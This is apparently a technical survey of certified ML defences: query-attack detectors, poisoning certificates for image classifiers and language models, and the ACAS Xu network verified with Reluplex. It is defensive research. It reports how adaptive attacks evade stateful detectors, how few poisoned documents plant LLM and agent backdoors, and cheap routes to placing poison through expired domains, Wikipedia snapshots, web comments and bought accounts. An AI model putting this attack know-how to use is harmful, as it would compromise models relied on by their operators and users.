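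*Blacklight* (2020) reports that this detector caught only a small share of an attack's queries because it reset after each detection. It also reports that a persistent attacker with several accounts could defeat the detector. Its own defence compares short fingerprints of each query with those of past queries from all accounts, so spreading an attack over several accounts does not hide it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences such as Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%.

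Those results did not hold against attackers who adapted. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the size and direction of their steps so that successive queries are just different enough to avoid detection. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) concludes that these defenses are not yet secure.

A stricter similarity threshold flags more attacks but also more ordinary users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) gives the example of successive pictures from a security camera, which are harmless but nearly identical. The problem could be worse for prompts. Thousands of students may ask almost the same homework question, while an attacker can express one harmful request in very different words.

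Detectors can use signs other than similarity between queries. In tests on malware detectors, *MalProtect* (2023) found that an attack using repeated queries evaded earlier history-based defences more than 60% of the time in most cases. Its own defence, which does not rely on similarity alone, limited evasion to at most about 18%. These results cover only the attacks tested, so a claim based on them has to assume that attackers will not find a better one.

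### What a query limit has to assume

A limit per account restricts an attacker only if the number of accounts is also limited. Suppose a filter allows 50 prompts a day from each account for the first half of 2027. One account allows 9,050 attempts, so an attacker with 100 accounts has 905,000. If attempts are independent, the chance of success per attempt must be below about 1 in 90 million to keep this attacker's chance of any success below 1%. Establishing such a rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 270 million independent trials without a successful attack. A certificate makes this testing unnecessary for the attempts it covers, but the success rate for uncertified attempts must still be established.

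The limit also counts only attempts the operator sees. Anyone can download Llama 2 and DistilBERT, and an attacker with a copy of the complete filter can test prompts offline and submit only one that works. If the filter is randomised, the attacker can use the copy to find the prompts that get through most often. The operator therefore has to assume either that attackers have no such copy or that the filter withstands unlimited offline testing.

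Chen, Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker can gain from access to the defence. They ran an automated attack with 50 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B, protected by each of four deterministic defences in turn. The protected model refused 98 to 100% of the requests when the attack had been developed on the language model alone, and none when it had been developed on the complete protected system. They counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, which is a rough measure but cannot account for so large a difference.

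Attackers without a copy of the target can still develop attacks on another model and transfer them, without querying the target until the final submission. Debenedetti and colleagues say that such attacks succeed less often because they do not fit the target exactly, and that training a substitute on the target's answers would require some flagged queries. Success rates can still be substantial when attackers have the underlying language model but not its defence. Across six attacks on another model, Vicuna-7B, protected by each of the same four deterministic defences, refusal rates ranged from 24 to 98%. At the lowest refusal rate, 76% of the requests got past the defence on the first submission, before a query limit could have had any effect.

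## What a poisoning certificate counts in image classifiers

Limits on queries and certificates for inputs offer little protection if attackers have already influenced what the model learned. Many operators collect training images from users or websites and cannot check each one. In a poisoning attack, an attacker changes the training data so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker wants. A poisoning certificate proves that the model's label for a particular input stays the same under any change to the training data within a poisoning budget, which is the maximum number of training samples an attacker can add, remove or alter.

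*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first poisoning certificates for deep networks against arbitrary changes to a limited number of training samples.

### One sample, one vote

Their method divides the training data among many networks and lets them vote.

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample into a number, assigns each training sample to one of k partitions. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the total by k and use the remainder.
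2. The operator trains a separate network on each partition.
3. Every network votes on a new picture, and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

Each sample that an attacker inserts or deletes changes exactly one partition. The other k − 1 partitions stay the same, and so do their networks' votes. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single sample gives the attacker full control of the affected network. The attacker can then move that network's vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two.

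Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning label c, and n_c′ the number for a rival c′. By Theorem 1, the label survives any combination of up to

ρ = min over c′ ≠ c of ⌊(n_c − n_c′ − t)/2⌋

insertions and deletions, where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one.

Suppose 620 of 1,000 networks vote "cat", 300 vote "dog" and 80 vote for other labels, so "cat" leads by 320 votes. After 160 insertions, the worst possible result is a tie at 460 votes each, which "cat" wins if it comes first in the list. If "dog" comes first, the certificate covers only 159 insertions.

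An altered sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may hash to a different partition. The certificate in the example therefore covers only 80 altered samples, or 79 if "dog" wins ties. A picture with one changed pixel counts as much as one the attacker has replaced completely.

Unlike a smoothing certificate, this certificate has no error probability, and it holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and chooses which partition each sample goes to. But with k partitions, it can cover at most k/2 changes, so large certificates need many partitions.

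### Conditions on the training program

The proof requires that the untouched partitions produce exactly the same networks as before. A training program can easily violate this.

The hash that assigns samples to partitions must depend only on the sample itself. If an operator instead assigned samples by order of arrival, the first to partition 1, the second to partition 2, and so on, an attacker who inserted one sample at the beginning would push every later sample into the next partition and might change all the networks.

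Training must also be deterministic. Networks usually start from random parameters and train on their data in random order, so two runs on the same partition can produce networks that vote differently. Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each partition and fix the random seed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* that otherwise a label might change between runs even with no attack.

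Finally, the networks must not share anything computed from untrusted data. Levine and Feizi found that the code they built on rescaled pictures with constants calculated from the whole training set, even when it trained a network on only a small part of that set. One inserted picture could have shifted those constants and slightly changed every network, so Levine and Feizi calculated separate constants for each partition. Starting all k networks from the same pretrained model creates the same problem unless that model's training data is trustworthy.

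*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the theorem in which every network can safely use all the data known to be clean. Only the items an attacker might have changed need to be partitioned, and the partition each one is assigned to must not depend on the others.

Levine and Feizi use this freedom in a variant that defends against attackers who can change labels but not pictures. All the networks share features learned from all the pictures without their labels, and each network learns labels only from its own partition. Changing a label doesn't move the picture to another partition, so it counts as one change.

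### Certified counts and their cost

The table shows how many changes to the training data leave the predicted label correct for at least half of the test pictures. The traffic signs come from a German collection with 43 classes.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy without attack | Insertions or deletions | Accuracy, pictures trusted | Label changes, pictures trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 95.6% | 485 |
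| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 97.1% | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 96.8% | 50 |

The 509 changes on MNIST are 0.85% of its 60,000 training samples, while the nine on CIFAR-10 are 0.018% of 50,000. Digits are so easy to classify that a network trained on about 20 of them is right half the time, and a majority vote of 3,000 such networks is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training set into 1,000 partitions leaves each network about 50 images. The average network is right 23% of the time, and the majority vote is wrong on more than half of the test images.

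Most of this drawback disappears if attackers can't add or alter pictures, because only the labels then have to be partitioned among the networks. An operator who collects pictures from the public can't make that assumption.

Partitioning reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, partitioned 1.28 million ImageNet images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network classified 52.5% correctly. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three partitions and 18.3% with 16, and even 16 partitions can certify at most eight changes. They suggest that before choosing k, an operator should train one network on a fraction 1/k of the data, because the vote is seldom accurate unless the individual networks are.

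The extra computation is easier to manage. Each network is trained on only a fraction of the data, so Wang and Feizi also made the networks smaller. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large network. But classification was slower because every picture has to go through all the networks. Classifying the 50,000 validation pictures took 78 to 119 seconds, depending on how many the processor handled at once, compared with about 14 seconds for the single network.

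### A lower bound on accuracy over the test set

Levine and Feizi certify each test image as if the attacker could use the whole poisoning budget against that image alone. But a poisoning attacker has to choose a single training set, and the resulting model classifies every input, whereas an attacker who alters inputs can design a separate change for each one.

Certificates for individual test pictures combine into a guarantee about accuracy on the whole test set. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that, with 50 partitions, 46.4% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures are certified to be classified correctly despite up to ten insertions or deletions in the training set. Each certificate holds for every training set within that budget, so they all hold together for whichever one the attacker chooses. Accuracy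 on the 10,000 test pictures therefore can't fall below 46.4% under such an attack. For new pictures from the same source, the margin of sampling error is about one percentage point.

The true minimum accuracy may be higher than the certified bound. Wang and colleagues give an example with two test pictures, in which the attacker has enough samples to change the label of either picture but not both. Neither picture has a certificate, so the bound is 0%, but accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

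Chen and colleagues calculate a collective certificate, which bounds the total damage that one poisoned training set can do across all the test pictures. Their program searches for the set of networks that would change the most correct labels if the attacker controlled them, given the attacker's budget. The guaranteed number of correct labels after the attack is the number before it minus the maximum number that the attack could change.

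Finding the exact maximum takes too long for 10,000 pictures in ten classes, so Chen and colleagues split the pictures into small groups, solve the problem for each group and add up the results. The total never understates the damage, because it lets the attacker choose a different set of networks for each group. With 50 partitions and up to ten insertions or deletions, this method guaranteed 5,113 correct CIFAR-10 labels, compared with 4,705 from separate certificates.

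Separate certificates identify 4,705 pictures whose labels will survive. The collective certificate guarantees that at least 5,113 will survive, but it doesn't identify them all. An operator who cares about average accuracy should prefer the collective certificate.

Neither figure shows that a particular input is protected. Someone who wants a car to misread one specific stop sign can use the whole poisoning budget on that sign and doesn't need to change any other label. The operator needs a certificate for that input, with a count at least as large as the attacker's budget. If any of several signs would do, the attacker can choose the one with the narrowest vote margin, much as a malware author chooses the file that a detector handles worst.

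The operator can compute such a certificate for each incoming picture, even if the training data is already poisoned. As with certificates for altered inputs, the proof also applies in reverse, from the poisoned data to the clean data. If the current votes give a count of 160 and the attacker made at most 160 insertions or deletions, the clean data would have produced the same label, whether right or wrong. The operator has to justify the assumed limit on the attacker's changes, since they cannot tell from the votes how many samples the attacker inserted.

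### Less pessimistic counts

The theorem assumes that one sample is enough to control a network, but real attacks often need more. Wang and Feizi put a black square in the middle of some ImageNet training pictures and gave them all the same false label, to teach the model to give that label to any picture with the square. With 32 such pictures, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single network and 23% against 16 partitions, although no certificate for 16 partitions covers 32 changes. With 384 pictures, it succeeded 97% of the time against the 16 partitions. Partitioning therefore gave limited protection beyond what the certificates prove, and a different attack might have overcome it with fewer pictures.

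Two newer methods prove larger counts by analyzing the effects of a changed sample more closely. Finite Aggregation, by Wang and colleagues, splits the data into k × d partitions and trains k × d networks, each on d partitions. Each network still trains on about 1/k of the data, but each sample reaches d networks, which may not all have voted for the winning label.

Suppose d is 32, and of the 32 networks that use a certain partition, 24 vote "cat", four vote "dog" and four vote for other labels. Switching a "cat" vote to "dog" cuts the lead of "cat" over "dog" by two, switching a vote for another label to "dog" cuts it by one, and the existing "dog" votes can't cut it further. An attacker who controls all 32 networks can therefore cut the lead by up to 52 votes, rather than the 64 assumed in the original theorem. To certify a label, the method adds up the reductions for the partitions that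 would help the attacker most.

On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, this raised the share of test images certified against ten changes to the training set from 46.4% to 50.3% without lowering ordinary accuracy. It required training 1,600 networks instead of 50, each on as much data as before.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many labels an attacker must change to switch each network's vote. Suppose ten networks vote 8 to 2 for "cat" over "dog", and "cat" wins ties. The attacker has to switch four votes from "cat" to "dog", so the original theorem certifies the prediction against three changed labels. If switching each vote takes 40 label changes in that network's partition, the attacker needs 160, and the certificate covers 159.

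The calculation relies on the fact that an infinitely wide network, trained in certain ways, gives the same results as a simpler method, which scores a new picture by adding up one term for each training picture. With two classes, changing a training picture's label reverses the sign of its term. If the terms are 4, 3, 3, 2, −2 and −1, their sum is 9, and a positive sum means "cat". Reversing the 4 leaves a sum of 1, and also reversing a 3 gives −5, so the attacker needs two changes. Reversing the largest terms first is always the attacker's best strategy, so the count is exact. For a vote among networks with ten classes, the calculation gives lower and upper limits that are nearly equal.

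These April 2026 results suggest that strong certificates do not need many partitions. On CIFAR-10, the median number of label changes that a correct prediction was certified to withstand was 219 with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. Even a single model without partitions had certified predictions for some CIFAR-10 pictures at up to 1,000 label changes, twice the maximum that the original theorem can certify for a vote among 1,000 networks.

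The advantage of 10 partitions over 1,000 depends on the learner, however. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found it with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training labels. With very weak regularisation, more partitions gave larger certificates. The medians Mohgaonkar and colleagues report are below the 392 and 645 label changes that Levine and Feizi certified with other learners, even though Levine and Feizi counted all test pictures and not just the correctly labelled ones.

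The exact counts cover only label changes and assume that the pictures can be trusted. They are also exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's outputs differ from those the theory predicts by an amount that shrinks as the network gets wider, so a certificate for the infinite network does not strictly prove anything about the network the operator runs.

### Backdoors that also change the input

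Deep Partition Aggregation covers only the training-data part of a backdoor attack, because the attacker also adds a trigger to the input. For an image with the trigger, its certificate shows that a model trained on the poisoned data gives the same label as one trained on the clean data. Wang and Feizi note that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

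*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) includes the trigger in the proof. It sets separate limits on the number of altered training samples, the change to each picture, the change to each label and the size of the trigger. The operator trains thousands of networks, each on a small random draw from the training set, and adds noise to the training pictures and to the picture being classified. The networks' average prediction decides the label.

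An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. An attack changes the distribution of the noisy data that the networks receive, and the proof bounds this change for every attack the operator wants to cover. If the distributions before and after the attack are close enough, the runner-up label cannot overtake the winning one.

Random draws help because most of them contain few poisoned samples. Let ε be the largest l2 change to a training picture, ε_t the largest trigger and s the number of altered pictures in a draw. The noise then has to hide a total l2 change of at most

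√(s · ε² + ε_t²).

Suppose an attacker alters 2% of the 13,007 ones and sevens in the MNIST training set, and both limits are 1. A draw of 100 pictures contains two altered ones on average, which gives a total change of about 1.7. A network trained on the full set would receive all 260 altered pictures, for a total change of about 16. Noise large enough to hide a change of that size would make the digits unrecognisable.

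On this task, Rose and Oprea certified over 45% of the test pictures with 2% of the training data poisoned. The certified accuracy of RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set, was trivial when more than 0.5% was poisoned. However, 45% is weak for a two-class task, since a constant classifier would score about half.

The framework allows attackers to alter samples but not to insert or delete them, and each certificate relies on estimates with an error probability of 0.1%. On MNIST, the benefit of limiting the change to each training picture almost disappeared when the limit rose from 1 to 2. Lorenz and colleagues used a white square of 4 by 4 pixels as a trigger. On a black background, it has an l2 size of 4, so these certificates would not cover it.

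## From certified counts to a claim about a language model's training data

A proof that changing k training samples won't change a model's answer is a statement about a dataset, but a company that trains a language model wants to make a claim about what people can do, for example that nobody with less than $10,000 can plant a harmful behaviour through its training data. To support that claim from the proof, the company has to know how many samples such an attack takes and how much it costs to place them.

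### How many documents an attack takes

Language models learn first from large amounts of web text (pretraining) and later from smaller, selected datasets (fine-tuning). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

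Earlier experiments had set the amount of poison as a percentage, such as 0.1% of the training data. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 documents. The 250 documents that sufficed make up 0.00016% of the tokens. If attacks need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage, a company can't dilute them by collecting more data, and collecting more gives attackers more places to post.

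The percentage of training data that is poisoned still matters for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of that percentage. They used higher percentages than a backdoor needs and did not measure backdoors.

The figure of 250 comes from testing a simple behaviour, writing gibberish. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning. In a separate test, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of the correct behaviour reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero, though a real company would not know which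 behaviour to correct.

More harmful behaviours seem to take more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a user's computer) run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for only 1.4% of the prompts that contained the trigger. This was a single training run, so the exact figure is uncertain.

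Fine-tuning follows the same pattern as pretraining. When Souly and colleagues planted the English-to-German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. An operator should therefore compare a certificate with the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, not with the percentage of the dataset they make up.

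### What it costs to place them

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and users download the pictures later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the same addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 of its 408 million captioned pictures. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 pictures was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

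Text is also vulnerable. Language models often train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if an editor soon reverts the page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring defences such as blocked addresses and edit limits. They also checked two of the image datasets and found no sign that anyone had already bought domains to poison them.

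Attackers can also poison training data through the comment sections of ordinary websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many planted comments would reach a training set. It simulates the comments on stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

1. About 3.4% of pages have a comment section.
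2. The software that extracts text from pages keeps 71.9% of the comments.
3. Of the pages with these comments, 5.5% pass the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. Most of these attempts would fail because the page has no comments, and an attacker can skip such pages. If every comment section accepted the attacker's text, about 6,300 comments would be enough, and a cautious claim should start from that number. The true number could be much higher, because real sites may block automated comments and other companies may filter differently.

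### Targeted Partition Aggregation

In the image classifiers, each partition of the training data produced one network with one vote. Language models can vote on each token in the same way, but they choose each token based on the earlier ones. If poisoning changes the second token, the models vote on the third in a different context, and the original vote count for the third token no longer applies.

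*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore uses the smallest count among the answer's tokens. Suppose the votes on four successive tokens withstand 9, 6, 8 and 2 changed samples. The first three tokens together then withstand six changes, and all four together withstand two.

They call an answer stable if no permitted change to the training data can alter any of its tokens. This is often stricter than necessary, because "You should clean the surface" and "To clean the surface" are equally harmless. They call an answer valid if no permitted change can turn it into an output on a stated list of harmful outputs. Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many samples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output.

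Suppose 500 models vote on which tool an assistant should use. "Search email" gets 220 votes, "read email" 200, "list files" 80 and "delete files" none. An attacker who controls ten models can create a tie by moving their votes from "search email" to "read email", so the choice is stable against only nine changes. Bringing "delete files" into a tie for first place takes at least 140 changes, with 80 votes moved from "search email" and 60 from "read email", which leaves those two and "delete files" with 140 each. The assistant is therefore safe from choosing "delete files" for up to 139 changes.

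Validity suits tool calls because the operator can list the available tools. It is less useful for free text, because a certificate that rules out the words "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out the same advice in other words.

Ghitu and Wicker tested tool calling by splitting 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, on each partition, and treated any other valid tool call as harmful. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the training data, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 partitions. The paper's figure of 0.5% poisoned data comes from this result. Altering an example counts as two changes here too, so the certificate covers alterations to only about 0.25% of the examples. The vote picked the right tool for 67% of the prompts.

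The second experiment concerned preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. It used only 20 partitions, so no certificate could cover more than ten changes. The table gives ranges over three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In the run-off variant, the models vote again between the two leading tokens.

| Changed samples | Stable tokens, simple vote | Stable tokens, run-off vote | Tokens before a listed harmful answer becomes possible |
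|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8–6.3 | 8.0–8.3 | 20.5–25.4 |
| 5 | 1.3–2.1 | 3.2–4.5 | 18.5–21.8 |
| 9 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.8–1.3 | 8.2–9.2 |

The eight stable tokens the paper reports are therefore an average for a single changed sample, and they cover only the first few words of an answer. With nine changed samples, even the first token is often unprotected.

Ghitu and Wicker also ran an actual attack on these models, which taught them to mention a name such as Tesla after a trigger phrase. In the three cases where it worked best against a single model, it succeeded 40 to 49% of the time. Against the vote of 20 models, it succeeded 1.9 to 5.7% of the time in those cases.

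No certificate explains this improvement, because the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, enough to reach all 20 partitions. A likely reason is that each voting model trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned samples, and the number of poisoned samples a model trains on largely determines whether a backdoor attack succeeds. Each voting model also trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model. The experiment does not separate the effect of shorter training from that of voting.

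The main practical obstacle is running so many models. On one graphics processor, a tool call took 0.3 seconds with one model and 150 seconds with 500. Enough processors in parallel could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but the operator would have to pay for them. In longer answers, all the models have to finish voting on one token before any can start on the next. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote almost six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median count to 163.

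### From documents to accounts and money

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on documents that users submit, and its checks limit each account to five. A certificate for 100 inserted documents then covers an attacker with 20 accounts. With a 21st account, the attacker can exceed the certified count. If the certificate covers k insertions, each account can submit m documents and an account costs c, an attacker has to spend at least

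(⌊k/m⌋ + 1) · c

to get beyond the certificate. This is a lower limit on the cost of a successful attack, which may need many more documents.

The claim therefore depends on the price of an account. Many platforms require a phone number and text a code to it, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average price of this access in the year to July 2025 ranged from a few cents to several dollars, depending on the country. The last column of the table assumes that the certificate covers 100 accounts instead of 100 documents.

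| Country of the phone number | Average price | 21 accounts | 101 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.10 | $10.10 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5.46 | $26.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $68.04 | $327.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $103.53 | $497.93 |

A certificate for 100 documents would thus hold against an attacker with $2 but not one with $3, if the company accepts British numbers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with purchased numbers, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Even at the lower rate, 21 American accounts would cost about $26.

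At American prices, a claim that holds against an attacker who spends up to $10,000 would need a certificate for about 192,000 documents. The 500 partitions in the tool-calling experiment can certify at most 250, so the company gains more by making accounts expensive than by enlarging the certificate. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. But such rules help only if the company refuses phone numbers from countries where they are cheaper.

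The company can also change what the certificate counts. If it assigns documents to partitions by account, all the documents from one account go to the same partition and can influence only one vote. The same proof then applies to accounts instead of documents, so a certificate for 100 covers 100 accounts, however many documents each one submits. For web data, the company could assign pages by domain. An attacker who bought an expired domain with thousands of pictures would then control one vote instead of hundreds.

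### What counts as one document

The conversion also assumes that one submission becomes one training sample. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one page into the training data can make it longer. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiment totaled 420,000 tokens. If the company splits long texts into samples of 1,680 tokens, a single account could supply all 250 samples in five documents of 84,000 tokens each. The limit per account therefore has to apply to samples or tokens.

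If a hash of the text determines a document's partition, exact copies all land in the same partition and do not weaken the certificate. Copies that differ by a word can land in different partitions, and removing duplicates may not catch them. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, filtering out duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived.

Some companies also have a model rewrite their training texts. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from attacks that rely on gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims they planted. If a company makes ten rewritten versions of each document and these versions are spread over the partitions, a certificate for 100 samples covers only ten original documents, or two accounts.

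Attackers may also edit or delete existing material. Since each edit counts as two changes, a certificate for 100 changes covers 50 edits, or ten accounts making five edits each. A limit on submissions does not stop an attacker from getting other people's documents removed, for instance by reporting them as abusive.

### Provenance and insiders

To count accounts or domains, the company has to know where each document came from. A web address is weak evidence of this, because the domain may have a new owner and a page on a trustworthy site may contain a stranger's comment. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

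Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture in a dataset, so that users can discard any picture that has changed. Six of the datasets they examined now include hashes, but three newer ones do not. The check also leads users to discard pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare against.

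A hash shows that a document has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the document was clean at the time. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who maintain and distribute the datasets are honest. An employee who can add documents directly does not need to buy accounts, and one who can change the training program or the assignment to partitions can make the proof no longer apply.

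Contractors are a more ordinary risk. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. One contractor who writes 100 examples could supply the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor needed. If the company puts all of a contractor's examples in the same partition, that contractor controls only one vote, but the company then needs many contractors who do not work together.

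### The shared base model

All 500 models in the tool-calling experiment started as copies of one pretrained model. Ghitu and Wicker certify changes to the fine-tuning data and take the pretrained model as given. The proof is correct under that assumption, but if someone has planted a backdoor in the pretrained model, all 500 copies inherit it. They might then all vote for the attacker's command, giving it the largest possible certified count.

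Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that this could happen. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, about 500,000 documents, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data in three stages. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

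Other backdoors fade with fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over its rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoning raised this preference by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning but by less than three afterwards. Larger models lost more of the effect in these experiments but kept more of it in those of Hu and colleagues. An operator therefore can't assume that clean fine-tuning will repair a poisoned base model.

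Partitioning the pretraining data as well would close the gap in the proof, but the models would lose too much quality for this to be practical. Withstanding 250 inserted documents requires at least 500 partitions. The model with 13 billion parameters was trained on 260 billion tokens, so dividing them among 500 models would give each 520 million. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, a 500th of the original size.

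For now, an operator who relies on such a certificate has to name the base model in the security claim and state the assumption that nobody has poisoned it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by allowing only listed commands or asking a person to approve risky ones. These checks can stop a harmful command whether the backdoor came from pretraining or fine-tuning, but no certificate covers them, so the operator needs separate evidence that they work.

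## A verified collision-avoidance network and the program that runs

Most certificates in the earlier cases hold only around a single input. If a network has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, a proof can cover a whole class of situations. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of an early version built from neural networks.

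### Inputs and advisories

ACAS Xu began as a table that lists the best advisory for each combination of sensor readings. The table takes more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers, while networks trained to imitate it take less than 3 MB. The system uses seven quantities:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
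- ψ, the intruder's heading, also measured from the aircraft's own heading
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

A separate network handles each of the 45 combinations of τ (nine values) and previous advisory (five), so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

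### A property that covers a whole region

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues proved concerns head-on encounters. In words, if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network always orders a turn. With angles in radians and s for the score, the exact statement is:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then s(clear of conflict) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}.

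The program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the network is linear, and standard methods can find a violation or rule it out. Trying every combination would mean about 10^90 cases. Reluplex instead solves the linear equations while some ReLUs still have the wrong output for their input, corrects these one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when a ReLU needs repeated corrections. For the head-on property, it took 52,080 splits and just under eight hours to find that none of the 42 networks tested had a violation.

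The result covers every situation in the region, so it doesn't depend on whether incoming situations resemble a test set. It also establishes that the advisory meets a stated requirement, not just that it stays the same.

The region is small, however. It fills about one part in 40 million of the networks' operating range, and it leaves out the mirror-image headings between −3.14 and −3.10. Broader properties were harder to prove, as these examples show:

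| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Distant and much slower intruder | "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Large vertical separation, any position and speed | no strong turn | no answer in time for the 1 network tested |
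| Large vertical separation, intruder behind on one side, previous advisory "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | violated by the 1 network tested |

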